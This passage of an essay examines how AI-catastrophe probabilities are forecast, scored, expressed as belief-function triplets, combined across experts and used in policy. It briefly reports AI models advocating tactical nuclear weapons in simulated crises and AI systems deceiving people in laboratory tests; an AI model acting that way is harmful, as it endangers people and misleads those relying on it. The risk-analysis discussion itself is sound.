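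A forecasting record on smaller harms would be more relevant. The same survey asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave it a 62% chance by 2050, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%. Both experts and superforecasters think that such an event, if it happens, is as likely as not to happen by 2035. The outcome would be evidence about how well these groups judge danger, although an event that kills 50 people may have quite different causes from one that kills hundreds of millions.

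AI systems can now make forecasts too, and they have the same problem. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that they equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but that researchers still need to learn how their accuracy declines on less ordinary ones.

### A hundred million forecasts

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even a long record on other questions couldn't show whose small probabilities to trust. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event. F always reports it, and G does too, except that G reports 1% when the true probability is lower. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and F and G forecast different events. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that F and G would each have to make about a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of getting the better logarithmic score, and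 about a trillion for the same chance under the Brier score.

The numbers are so large because G's rule affects only one event in 100, and costs very little even then. Let ε be G's lowest forecast, 0.01. If an event's true probability p is below ε, G's expected Brier penalty is higher than F's by (ε − p)². Averaged over all events, G's extra penalty is

Brier score: ε³/3 = 0.00000033

logarithmic score: about ε²/4 = 0.000025.

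Luck affects the scores far more than G's extra penalty does. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of a single score at about 0.1, so an average over N forecasts has a standard deviation of √(0.1/N). This shrinks to roughly the size of the penalty when N is around 1/ε⁴ (a hundred million) for the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ (a trillion) for the Brier score. These values of N are rough, and a fuller calculation gives about two billion and two trillion.

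The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends heavily on the set-up. If F and G forecast the same events, their luck cancels out on the 99% of events where they agree. The number needed then falls to between 100,000 and 150,000 under either score.

Spreading the true probabilities evenly also raises the number of events needed, because it makes nearly all of them useless for the comparison. If you use only events with true probabilities spread evenly below 1%, you need between 1,000 and 1,500. If the true probabilities are all one in a million, a few hundred events are enough to show that 1% is too high. If 299 independent events each had a true probability of 1%, the chance that none of them would happen would be 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%.

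You could detect a systematic overestimate of rare events by collecting a forecaster's 1% forecasts and counting how many came true. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody could detect it, but that is true only of someone who looks just at average scores on ordinary questions. For human extinction, it is hard to find even one comparable case, let alone 299. Having more forecasters doesn't help, because all their forecasts would be tested against the same event.

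Narayanan and Kapoor also think scoring pushes forecasts of rare events upwards. The logarithmic penalty is infinite if you give a probability of 0 to something that happens, so they say an unsure forecaster should report the higher end of their range. But a proper score rewards reporting the average. If you think the chance of an event is equally likely to be one in a million or 2%, you get the best expected score by reporting about 1%. This is 10,000 times the lower figure, but it is also the probability you should bet with, so it is not an exaggeration.

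### Visible errors or false assurance?

One reading of this record is that the numerical forecasts were useful because they could be checked. The superforecasters gave an early gold medal a 2.3% chance and were too low on three other AI questions as well, so anyone can see that they underestimated AI. If they had called an early gold medal "unlikely", they could have said afterwards that unlikely things happen. Philip Tetlock, who helped to run the tournament, complained at a conference that experts prefer phrases such as "a distinct possibility", which can mean anything from 20% to 80%. He thinks that prominent experts have little reason to give numbers, because they can lose status if they are wrong (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026).

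On the other reading, the numbers gave false assurance before the results came in. In 2022, someone planning for AI's effect on mathematics could have consulted forecasters with an outstanding record and been told that a gold medal was about 13 years away, when it took only three. Narayanan and Kapoor object that a probability looks better supported than a verbal judgement even when it is only a guess. The figure of 2.3%, for example, looks like the result of a calculation.

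Both readings are right for forecasts of AI's abilities. The numbers misled people for up to three years, until results exposed the error and gave the panel's forecasters a chance to adjust. For forecasts of extinction, only the risk of false assurance applies so far. The superforecasters' 0.38% looks as precise as their 2.3%, but no result since 2022 could have shown that it was wrong.

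## What do belief functions add to estimates of AI catastrophe?

The superforecasters' median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, but the figure doesn't show how much evidence they thought they had. In his May 2026 brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, Lohn presumes that their confidence in a catastrophe was much lower than 0.38%, and thinks it would be useful to know how much lower.

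Lohn argues that ignorance matters far more than randomness for questions about AI catastrophe. He cites simulated crises in which AI models advocated using tactical nuclear weapons 95% of the time. The 95% figure is a measured frequency, but experts still don't know how real crises will develop or how far leaders would defer to an AI's advice.

He wants policymakers to keep asking experts for a probability, and to add two questions:

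- How strong is the evidence that the catastrophe will happen?
- How strong is the evidence that it will not?

The answers give C and N in the confidence triplet [C, N, I], and whatever remains is I, the expert's ignorance.

*The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, who called a 10% chance of doom "not unreasonable" but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". A belief function could express both parts of this remark. The triplets [0.1, 0.9, 0] and [0.01, 0.09, 0.9] both give 10% under Lohn's conversion, C/(C+N). Someone who gives the first triplet is claiming to know the odds of doom as well as those of a die roll. The second, with 90% ignorance, is much closer to what Hinton said.

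### Can 0.1% and 25% go with the same Belief?

In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the skeptics' initial median probability of catastrophe was 0.1% and the concerned group's was 25%. Lohn points out that two groups this far apart could have the same Belief in catastrophe. The table shows his triplets and adds, for comparison, the pignistic probability, which splits ignorance equally.

| | Triplet | Belief | Plausibility | C/(C+N) | Pignistic |
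| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skeptics | [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] | 0.0005 | 0.5005 | 0.001 | 0.25 |
| Concerned | [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] | 0.0005 | 0.9985 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

If these were the groups' real triplets, the two groups would agree about the evidence for catastrophe but disagree about the evidence against it and about how much they don't know. Lohn offers this only as a mathematical possibility. Based on the reasons the participants gave, he expects the concerned group would have a high C and the skeptics a high N.

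The example depends on how the triplets are converted to probabilities. The two probabilities differ 250-fold under C/(C+N) but only twofold under the pignistic conversion. In the footnote that gives his formula, Lohn describes ignorance as "effectively a uniform prior", meaning a starting probability of 0.5. But someone who starts at 0.5 and receives evidence as thin as the concerned group's should hardly move from there. Combining a 50–50 starting point with each triplet by Dempster's rule gives 0.33 for the skeptics and 0.50 for the concerned group.

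Any conversion has to assign some share of the ignorance to catastrophe. If that share is a, the probability is

p = C + aI.

The pignistic conversion sets a, the share of ignorance assigned to catastrophe, at 1/2. Lohn's formula sets a equal to p, so the skeptics assign 0.1% of their ignorance to catastrophe and the concerned group assigns 25%. The 250-fold disagreement therefore remains, but it is now about how the unknowns would turn out.

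The two groups could also share a Belief of 0.0005 under the pignistic conversion, with triplets of [0.0005, 0.9985, 0.001] for the skeptics and [0.0005, 0.5005, 0.499] for the concerned group. But the skeptics would have almost no ignorance, whereas in Lohn's version their ignorance is about 50%. Under his formula, the groups can share a Belief only if it is 0.001 or lower, and the concerned group's ignorance must then be at least 99.6%. AI safety researchers seem unlikely to say they know so little about their own subject.

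If experts answer all three questions, no conversion is necessary. Suppose an expert gives a probability of 0.25, a C of 0.1 and an N of 0.2. Ignorance is 0.7, and a is (0.25 − 0.1)/0.7, or about 0.21. Lohn's formula would have turned the same C and N into a probability of 0.33. This difference is a good reason to follow his advice and keep asking for the probability. It is also a reason to avoid his suggested shortcut of asking only for a probability and a Plausibility, then working out the triplet from his formula. With a probability of 0.25 and a Plausibility of 0.8, the formula gives a Belief of 0.067, but under the pignistic conversion no triplet fits these answers.

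Reporting ignorance can also change which action a decision rule recommends. In the earlier example of a government that can proceed with a technology, add safeguards or halt, the government proceeds if it uses a probability of 0.001. Under maxmin, which judges each option by its worst case, the skeptics' Plausibility of 0.5005 leads it to halt. Lohn expects that high ignorance may produce "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" and more aggressive policy. But Plausibility is high for almost anything that people have little evidence against, including the claim that AI will prevent some other catastrophe, so a policymaker who hears only the Plausibility of harm gets a one-sided picture.

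### Two experts who nearly agree

Lohn next considers two hypothetical experts who are 15% and 20% confident in catastrophe. The result of combining their estimates depends on whether the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, certainty that no catastrophe will happen, or a mixture of the two. For the mixture, Lohn counts each remainder as belief that no catastrophe will happen, but treats each expert as only 30% reliable. This gives the triplets [0.045, 0.255, 0.7] for the first expert and [0.06, 0.24, 0.7] for the second.

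| Reading of the remainder | Rule | Belief | Plausibility | C/(C+N) | Pignistic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignorance | Dempster or Yager | 0.32 | 1 | 1 | 0.66 |
| No catastrophe | Dempster | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| No catastrophe | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| Mixture | Dempster | 0.08 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| Mixture | Yager | 0.08 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| Mixture | Logarithmic pooling | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.40 |

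Belief ranges from 0.03 to 0.32, though the experts' estimates barely differ. Most of this spread comes from different ways of interpreting the remainder. Asking the experts for N directly, as in Lohn's second question, would settle which interpretation is right. The choice of rule affects Belief less here, but it greatly affects Plausibility if the experts assign nothing to ignorance.

The last two columns, which Lohn doesn't give, show the results of converting to a single probability. In the first row, his formula gives catastrophe a probability of 100%, because neither expert has any evidence against it.

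The 30% reliability is also hard to choose, and raising it has the odd effect of first increasing Belief in catastrophe and then reducing it. Under Dempster's rule, the combined Belief is 0.08 if the experts are 30% reliable, 0.11 if they are 60% reliable and 0.04 if they are fully reliable. This happens because higher reliability strengthens the experts' evidence both for and against catastrophe, and the evidence against it eventually outweighs the evidence for it.

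The second row has a hidden assumption. Lohn notes that Dempster's rule gives the same 4.2% as Bayes' theorem when there is no ignorance. That is true if both experts started at 50% and independent evidence brought them down to 15% and 20%. But suppose both started at 1%, and independent evidence raised their estimates. The combined odds are then

(0.15/0.85) × (0.20/0.80) / (0.01/0.99) = 4.4,

which is a probability of 81%. The experts' final probabilities are the same in both cases. To combine them as independent evidence, you need to know where they started as well as where they ended up.

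### Ten experts who have read the same papers

Suppose ten experts each give the triplet [0.15, 0, 0.85]. If you treat them as independent, Dempster's rule gives a combined Belief in catastrophe of

1 − 0.85¹⁰ = 0.80.

With 50 such experts, the combined Belief would be 0.9997. If the ten experts gave [0.15, 0.85, 0] instead, it would be about three in 100 million. Neither figure sensibly summarizes a group of experts who all say 15%.

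The calculation goes wrong because experts on AI catastrophe mostly aren't independent. They read many of the same papers, go to the same conferences and know one another's published estimates. Suppose all ten rely on papers that have a 0.2 probability of being sound, and each expert has a 0.75 probability of interpreting them correctly. One expert's testimony alone then gives a Belief of 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15, and all ten together give 0.2 × (1 − 0.25¹⁰), or almost exactly 0.2. The combined Belief can't exceed the reliability of the shared source, as with the witnesses who repeated the butler's story.

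*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) is about how to assess arguments that a system is safe. It distinguishes statistical independence, which concerns random variables, from evidential independence, which concerns sources of information. Two experts who share all their sources are not evidentially independent, even if they disagree.

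One could try to estimate the overlap between each pair of experts, but ten experts form 45 pairs. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty with the inputs to risk models, and reports that most current models assume the inputs are independent, which it says is rarely justified. The paper also discusses using language models as simulated experts. Ten of those would overlap even more, since their training data have so much in common.

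For experts who have reviewed the same articles, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which leaves ten identical triplets unchanged. That is much better than 0.80. But as in Zadeh's example, a zero from one expert makes the pooled value zero, whatever the others assign. If one expert gives [0.15, 0, 0.85] and another gives [0.1, 0.6, 0.3], the equally weighted pool is [0.20, 0, 0.80]. The second expert's evidence against catastrophe is lost because the first had none to report. This would happen regularly, since a zero in a triplet often means only that the expert has no evidence. A simple average gives [0.125, 0.3, 0.575], which at least keeps that evidence.

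A more promising approach is to divide the question by evidence, as Shafer advised, and then use different rules within and between the parts. Experts would judge each body of evidence separately, and an analyst would average their triplets for that body before combining the bodies by Dempster's rule. Suppose the averages are

- tests of current models: [0.1, 0.1, 0.8]
- theoretical arguments: [0.2, 0, 0.8]
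- the history of other technologies: [0, 0.4, 0.6]

Dempster's rule combines these into [0.18, 0.38, 0.44]. Adding experts with the same opinions would not change this result, but a new kind of evidence could. The rule requires the three bodies of evidence to be independent, which is doubtful if, say, theorists designed the tests. But this is a judgement about three bodies of evidence instead of ten people, and others can inspect it.

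### Can people answer the two questions?

The most relevant evidence is Curley's 2007 experiment, in which 66 graduate students, none of them in law, judged evidence about a fictional murder with seven suspects. After a training session, each student judged 18 single pieces of evidence, then four pairs and 17 sets of three. Each piece pointed to certain suspects. For example, a student who learned that the victim had recently fired suspects A, B and E might assign 0.4 to {A, B, E} and the remaining 0.6 to the set of all seven.

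In 95% of the answers about single pieces of evidence, the students put mass only on the suspects the evidence pointed to or on the whole list. If they had been thinking of probabilities, they would have shifted the remainder to the other suspects. In an earlier study with cruder training materials, only 59% of answers fit this pattern. An expert asked the two questions for the first time at a hearing would have had no training.

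The students' uncommitted mass, which represents ignorance, also fell as it should when they got more evidence, averaging 0.53 after one piece, 0.32 after two and 0.20 after three. Their numbers were sensible on average, at 0.83 for a matching blood type and 0.21 for a missing baseball when a suspect was a baseball fan. But students differed a lot about the same piece of evidence, with standard deviations between 0.19 and 0.33.

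Curley then looked at evidence that pointed to different suspects. On average, the students left 0.27 of their belief uncommitted, close to the 0.25 that Dempster's rule gives and well below the 0.44 from Yager's rule. The average is misleading, though, because two-thirds of the answers were more extreme than either rule's result. When evidence conflicted, seventeen students consistently kept their confidence and eight consistently left more belief uncommitted. The other 41 had no clear pattern. If AI experts vary like this, two of them could report very different amounts of ignorance from the same evidence because they react differently to conflict in it.

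The experiment shows that people can learn to express evidence and ignorance separately. It can't show that their Beliefs were accurate, because the case had no real murderer and Curley told the students there was no right answer. The task was also easier in some ways than judging AI catastrophe, because the list of suspects was complete and the students could see which suspects each piece of evidence pointed to.

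Curley also warned that the results might not extend to contradictory evidence, such as two witnesses who disagree about whether something happened, or two people who interpret the same facts through different assumptions. The skeptics and the concerned group disagreed largely in the second way. The AI question is simpler in one respect, because a yes-or-no question needs only three masses, while a question with seven suspects allows up to 127. Curley suggested a shorthand in which people assign mass only to single answers and to the whole list. For a yes-or-no question, this shorthand is the confidence triplet.

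### What would an answer of 0.15 mean?

Lohn offers two wordings for each question, "How certain are you?" and "How strong is the evidence?" An expert may answer the first with an ordinary probability. The second has no obvious scale, and the answers may not fit into a triplet. An expert who sees strong evidence on both sides might reasonably say 0.6 for catastrophe and 0.7 against, which add up to 1.3.

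Belief functions can handle these answers if the expert means two separate bodies of evidence. Dempster's rule combines [0.6, 0, 0.4] and [0, 0.7, 0.3] into [0.31, 0.48, 0.21]. But someone has to tell the expert whether to report the strength of each body of evidence separately or to weigh both sides together first.

The word "plausible" may cause similar trouble. Lohn considers its familiarity an advantage, but in ordinary speech, calling a story plausible implies that something supports it. In the technical sense, a claim that nobody has investigated has a Plausibility of 1, because there is no evidence against it.

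One could give the scale a meaning with Shafer's witness. A C of 0.15 would mean that the evidence is as strong as the word of a witness who is reliable 15% of the time. Another option is to count cases, as people do in subjective logic, a relative of Dempster-Shafer theory that uses the same three numbers under the names belief, disbelief and uncertainty. With r cases for a claim, s against it and a constant W, the triplet is

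C = r/(r + s + W), N = s/(r + s + W), I = W/(r + s + W).

With W = 2, the earlier example of twenty AI releases without a catastrophe gives [0, 0.91, 0.09]. The numbers now have a clear meaning, but they depend on the choice of reference class, as in Walley's model.

### What Lohn concedes, and what has happened since

Lohn considers it an important shortcoming that the various combination rules give different and sometimes strange results. He also admits that Belief and Plausibility, like probabilities, are attempts to quantify the unknowable, and that policymakers should be as sceptical of them as of probabilities. Experts might be less accurate with Belief and Plausibility because they have practised probability more, or more accurate if it is easier to judge how reliable a source is than whether its claim is true. Finding out would take more AI catastrophes than he hopes will ever happen.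 He thinks the main reason to change is to think and communicate more clearly about risk, rather than to be more accurate.

These concessions are fair, but the brief's main proposed benefit is also untested. Lohn expects the extra questions to resolve, or at least clarify, disagreements between experts. Researchers could test that without waiting for a catastrophe, and they could test accuracy on questions with known answers.

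As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a reply to the brief or put its two questions to a panel of AI experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts that appeared the month after the brief, reported probabilities. The experts gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm in 18 of 24 areas of AI risk if current trends continued for five years. The study counted more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as catastrophic, so these figures aren't comparable with those for extinction. It used the Delphi method, in which experts revise their answers after seeing a summary of the group's, so their answers are even harder to treat as independent.

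*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, by Jackson, Lohn and colleagues, came out of a workshop with 22 experts. It calls for explicit representation of uncertainty from lack of knowledge, but doesn't list belief functions among its research priorities. It also notes that many risk models cover only some of the ways a catastrophe could happen, so their totals may be lower bounds, which fits the idea of Belief. Such a model could help to estimate C, but it wouldn't supply N, because finding few routes to catastrophe is different from having evidence that none exists.

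### What a first study should measure

A first study could recruit experts on both sides of the dispute and assign them at random to three groups. The first would give only a probability. The second would also answer Lohn's two questions, after training like Curley's. The third would give a probability and describe the strength of the knowledge behind it, as *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) recommends. Triplets would have to outperform this simpler method, because people can use it without learning new mathematics.

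The researchers should first check whether the triplets make sense. C and N shouldn't add up to more than 1, and an expert's probability should lie between C and C + I if the expert treats these as limits. The same people should give similar answers a few weeks later. The researchers should also give half of the experts an extra file of relevant evidence and see whether their reported ignorance falls. Evidential deep learning, which trains networks to output a measure of ignorance, did poorly on a similar test, so the researchers shouldn't assume that experts will pass.

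The study should then test Lohn's claim about disagreement by comparing C, N, I and a between skeptics and concerned experts. If the two groups give similar values of C, he is right that they agree about the evidence for catastrophe. If they differ mostly in a, the study will have shown where they disagree without reducing the disagreement. That would still be useful, since the experts could then discuss what they expect the missing evidence to show. The experts should also list the papers and findings they relied on, so that an analyst can see how much of their evidence is shared.

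Researchers need questions with known answers to measure accuracy. Thierry, Hoarau and colleagues (2022) show how to collect belief functions for such questions in *Real bird dataset with imprecise and uncertain values*. They asked people in France to identify birds in photos, and in most experiments people could choose several species if they were unsure. People also rated their certainty from 1 to 7, and the researchers proposed converting each rating to a mass of (rating − 1)/6. Someone who chose "carrion crow or rook" with a rating of 4 would put 0.5 on that pair and leave 0.5 on the full list of species.

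In the experiment with five species to choose from, 57% of the answers named more than one. In another experiment, people who named a single species and were "totally certain" were right 91% of the time. The formula gives those answers a Belief of 1, which is too high. Researchers could run the same check on AI questions that will have answers within a year, such as test scores or the number of reported accidents.

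For those questions, the researchers could see whether experts who report more ignorance make larger errors, as Lyon found for people who gave wider ranges. They could also compare the Brier scores of all three groups. If thinking separately about the evidence for and against an outcome improves people's probabilities, the two questions would be worth asking even if nobody combined the triplets.

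## Should governments rely on probabilities of AI catastrophe?

Experts' probabilities of AI catastrophe can differ by a factor of 100 or more. If experts also reported Belief and Plausibility, a government would learn more about how much they know, but it would still have to decide whether to act on their estimates. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it should not. They don't mind researchers making such forecasts or companies using them for their own decisions, but they object to governments using them, because a government that restricts people has to be able to explain why.

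### Numbers that nobody can justify

Narayanan and Kapoor say that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This puts a state in a different position from a forecaster offering odds on a horse, who owes no explanation to people who can decline the bet. One of their examples of such a limit is restricting the open release of AI models, which would make people and companies who benefit from those models give them up because of a speculative risk.

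They think a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic in only three ways:

- Past cases. A car insurer can look at similar drivers, and choosing a different group of them might change the estimate by 20%, which is good enough. For human extinction from AI, people have looked at extinct animals, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these tells us whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.
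- A theory. Nobody has seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. Physics and data from nuclear tests show roughly how big an impact would darken the skies long enough to ruin agriculture. AI has no comparable theory.
- Personal judgement, backed by a track record. But skill at predicting elections may not carry over to AI catastrophe, and extinction forecasts can't be scored.

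This is a good argument against a government citing 10% as if it were an established fact. It is weaker against restrictions in general, because you can sometimes know that a measure reduces a risk, as a seat belt does, without knowing how large the risk is.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader asked how they could be confident of this if forecasts are so unreliable. They could be right that restrictions would increase the risk without knowing how large the risk is. But they would need some theory of how restrictions affect it, and they have argued that theories in this area are poor.

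A government can't learn from a single probability of catastrophe how much its own policy would change the risk. Suppose an asteroid is heading for Earth and everyone is sure that engineers will deflect it. The probability of an impact is close to zero because of the planned deflection, so the low probability is no reason to cancel it. The same problem has already arisen with AI. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration between skeptics and people concerned about AI, three of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts because of how governments and the public were responding. A government that relaxed when it saw the lower forecasts would remove the reason for them. Governments should ask for two probabilities, one with the policy and one without it.

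### Could anything correct the numbers?

In 1662 the merchant John Graunt used parish death records to estimate that about 36 of every 100 children born in London died before their sixth birthday. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* (2026) contrasts this with P(doom), a person's probability that AI will cause human extinction or something comparable. If Graunt had doubled his figure, the parish records would have shown that the figure was wrong. If someone's P(doom) is 30%, neither a catastrophe nor a good outcome would show that the number was wrong, because 30% allows for both.

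A single 30% forecast of rain cannot be tested either. Rain forecasts are testable because there are many of them, while P(doom) concerns one event. Even so, some P(doom) estimates can be tested over time. Suppose one person gives a 95% chance of extinction by 2030 and another gives 1%. If people are still alive in 2031, the first person had given that outcome a 5% chance and the second 99%, so the evidence favours the second by about 20 to 1. If the two forecasts were 10% and 1%, it would favour the second by only 0.99/0.90, or 1.1 to 1. Survival can therefore discredit confident predictions of early extinction, but it can hardly distinguish between the lower probabilities that most experts give.

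Cosmos Institute makes the better point that there is a gap between what researchers can measure and the catastrophe P(doom) refers to. In the COVID pandemic, epidemiologists could test models that used hospital admissions data against actual deaths. AI researchers can measure how often an AI system deceives people in a laboratory, but no tested model connects that rate to the probability of extinction.

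The essay also discusses an argument by the philosopher Alan Hájek. An event belongs to many reference classes, and its probability can depend on which one you choose. Philosophers usually consider this a problem for people who define probability as frequency. *The reference class problem is your problem too* (Hájek, 2007) argues that versions of the other main interpretations face it as well, including the one that treats probability as a degree of belief. Hájek thinks the versions that escape the problem leave it unclear why probability should guide anyone's actions. If he is right, a forecaster can't avoid the problem by calling a probability merely a personal credence and still expect a government to act on it.

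But Hájek's argument applies to car accidents as much as to AI, so it can't explain why P(doom) is unusually bad. The difference is that P(doom) varies much more with the choice of base rate. In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), Scott Alexander gives two base rates for AI killing everyone. None of the hundred or so major inventions since the start of agriculture has wiped out humanity, which suggests 0%. But about a dozen times, he says, a more intelligent human-like species has replaced its predecessor and wiped it out, which suggests 100%. He offers these to show that people can pick base rates to suit their conclusions, which is called "reference class tennis".

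Insurers also have the advantage of making many predictions at once. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that when there are many predictions, statistical tools can greatly reduce the reference class problem, although they can't solve it for any individual case. A government estimating the probability of AI catastrophe lacks this advantage because it has only one case.

### Do decisions imply probabilities anyway?

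Defenders of numerical forecasts reply that numbers make reasoning easier to check. Suppose an official puts the chance of AI catastrophe at one in a million. The official also gives a 1% chance that an AI-enabled cyberattack will shut down the power grid for a day, and says that such an attack would raise the chance of catastrophe to one in a thousand. These estimates are inconsistent, because the chance of a catastrophe following such an attack is already 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, which is ten times the official's total. The mistake would have been hard to find if the official had said "negligible", "unlikely" and "somewhat more worrying" instead.

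Narayanan and Kapoor answer that policymakers turn the numbers back into vague feelings. For example, Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her P(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor add that 15% is about a thousand times higher than any probability they would call techno-optimistic. But they need a number to make that comparison, and readers learn more about the disagreement from it than from the word "optimist."

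You can't infer a probability of catastrophe from a government's decision unless you also know how the government values the outcomes. This weakens another of the defenders' arguments, that governments can't avoid probabilities because every decision implies one. In the earlier example, a government can proceed with a technology, add safeguards or halt. With the payoffs in that example, safeguards have the highest expected payoff if the probability of catastrophe is between about 6% and 13%, so choosing them seems to imply a probability in that range. But if a catastrophe would be ten times as bad, the same choice implies a probability between 0.7% and 1.5%.

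A government may also not be maximising expected utility. In the earlier example, the walker and the gardener both guarded against the worst case in the same forecast, and no single probability of rain could explain both choices. The same could be true of two government departments. If one policy is better than the alternatives at every probability, choosing it implies nothing about the probability.

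The claim is therefore too strong. But an official who rejects a restriction can still say how probable a catastrophe would have to be to justify the restriction. This requires judgements about costs and harms, which officials have to make anyway, and gives critics something specific to dispute.

### What follows from knowing nothing?

The economist Tyler Cowen thinks it is a mistake to argue over the probability of doom. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023), he points out that nobody foresaw the long-term effects of fire, the printing press or fossil fuels. He recommends "radical agnosticism" about AI, the view that every specific scenario, including extinction, is unlikely, and concludes that "we should take the plunge".

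Alexander calls it the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy to argue that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine. He imagines a starship 100 miles long approaching Earth. The aliens might have any of dozens of goals, such as trade, converts or uranium, and killing everyone is only one of them. You could make that goal seem less likely just by adding harmless goals to the list. The chance that the aliens are hostile also isn't zero just because nobody has proved that they are.

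This is a good reply to the claim that each scenario is unlikely. If there are 100 scenarios with a probability of 1% each, and 30 of them end in catastrophe, the probability of catastrophe is 30%. But Alexander leaves out an important part of Cowen's argument. Cowen thinks the relatively stable world most Americans grew up in is ending anyway, so stopping AI would not bring safety. If the United States stopped, for example, it might lose its lead to China, and it would not have AI's help with other dangers.

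This matters for cautious decision rules, such as judging each option by its worst case. In the earlier example, a government using that rule chose to halt, because halting had a known payoff of 0. Suppose instead that halting might lead to another catastrophe just as bad, and that nobody knows anything about its probability either. The worst case for halting is then −100, the same as for proceeding, so the rule no longer favours either option.

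Cowen's conclusion doesn't follow from ignorance either. He expects AI's benefits to outweigh its harms considerably, thinks a pause would help China, and sees no prospect of international cooperation. A real agnostic wouldn't make these predictions. Alexander's estimate of a 33% chance of extinction is also a judgement about AI, since he recommends 50% for total ignorance.

A comment on *Response to Tyler Cowen* pointed out that radical uncertainty about AI's safety should make optimists more pessimistic and pessimists more optimistic. How far they should move depends on what they would believe if they gave up their own model of how AI will develop. If t is the probability that your model is sound,

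p = t × (probability from your model) + (1 − t) × (fallback probability).

Suppose a pessimist and an optimist each give their own model a 50% chance of being sound.

| Probability from the model | Result with a fallback of 2% | Result with a fallback of 50% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 46% | 70% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 25% |

Someone who falls back on the record of past inventions will choose something like the first column, and someone who falls back on the fate of earlier human species may choose the second or something higher. You can admit that your model could be wrong and still not know which fallback to use.

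### Who has to prove what?

Let c be the cost of restricting a technology that would have been harmless, and L the loss from allowing one that causes a catastrophe. If restriction would prevent the catastrophe, it has the higher expected payoff when pL is greater than (1 − p)c, which means when

p > c / (c + L).

If c is 10 and L is 100, the threshold is about 9%. If L is 10,000, it is 0.1%.

The first threshold would favour restriction if the evidence showed that p was between 15% and 30%, and permission if it showed that p was between 1% and 5%. But if the evidence shows only that p is between 1% and 30%, neither side can prove its case, and the decision depends on which side has the burden of proof.

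Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on people who want restrictions, because restrictions limit freedom. Cowen took a similar view in a podcast interview, described in Cowen (2023), *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, saying that people who fear AI need to make a more convincing case. The philosopher Huw Price puts the burden on the other side, arguing in Price (2024), *Big bang, low bar*, that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less probable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. This matches the formula, in which the threshold falls as L rises.

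Price borrows a comparison from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while criminal courts let some guilty people go free to avoid convicting the innocent. Both set the burden of proof to avoid the worse error. Price would accept false alarms about AI to avoid missing a catastrophe, as an emergency room does, while Narayanan and Kapoor would require proof before restrictions, as a court does before punishment.

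Price suggests commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident per 10 million flights, as a crude standard for AI. He also recalls the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about the effect of cold on its seals. NASA's managers had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100.

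One objection is that a low enough bar would let anyone block anything by describing a terrible enough outcome. Price answers that this isn't relevant to AI, because the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. But Narayanan and Kapoor call these same probabilities unreliable, so Price's argument still depends partly on numbers they dispute. He could instead point out that leading AI researchers are worried, which is some evidence even if their numbers are poor.

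The physicist Adrian Kent criticised the safety assessments for a particle collider that some people feared might destroy the Earth. He notes in *Fundamental physics, existential risks and human futures* (2025) that a probability of at most 2 in 100,000 still allowed for about 100,000 expected deaths. But he adds that before acting on such a figure, one also needs a lower limit on the probability and should check whether other risks are as bad. An upper limit, like a high Plausibility, may show only that nobody has ruled the disaster out.

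Price's low bar is most convincing as a reason to investigate, because investigation is cheap. It is a weaker reason to halt AI development, because halting is expensive, which raises c. If Cowen is right, halting also carries catastrophic risks, and the low bar would apply to those too.

### Talking past each other

The burden of proof can also affect the probabilities themselves. In *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo describes two conventions for stating beliefs about unprecedented events. Some people report what their own model of the world implies, while others first allow for flaws in it that they can't identify, which Ngo calls Knightian uncertainty.

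Suppose someone following the first convention says there is a 90% chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. A listener following the second convention thinks the speaker is claiming to have accounted for everything, including the unknowns, and replies that nobody can predict the future that well. Both get frustrated, and they never discuss why the first person sees so few ways to survive. Ngo says this happened repeatedly in his debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI.

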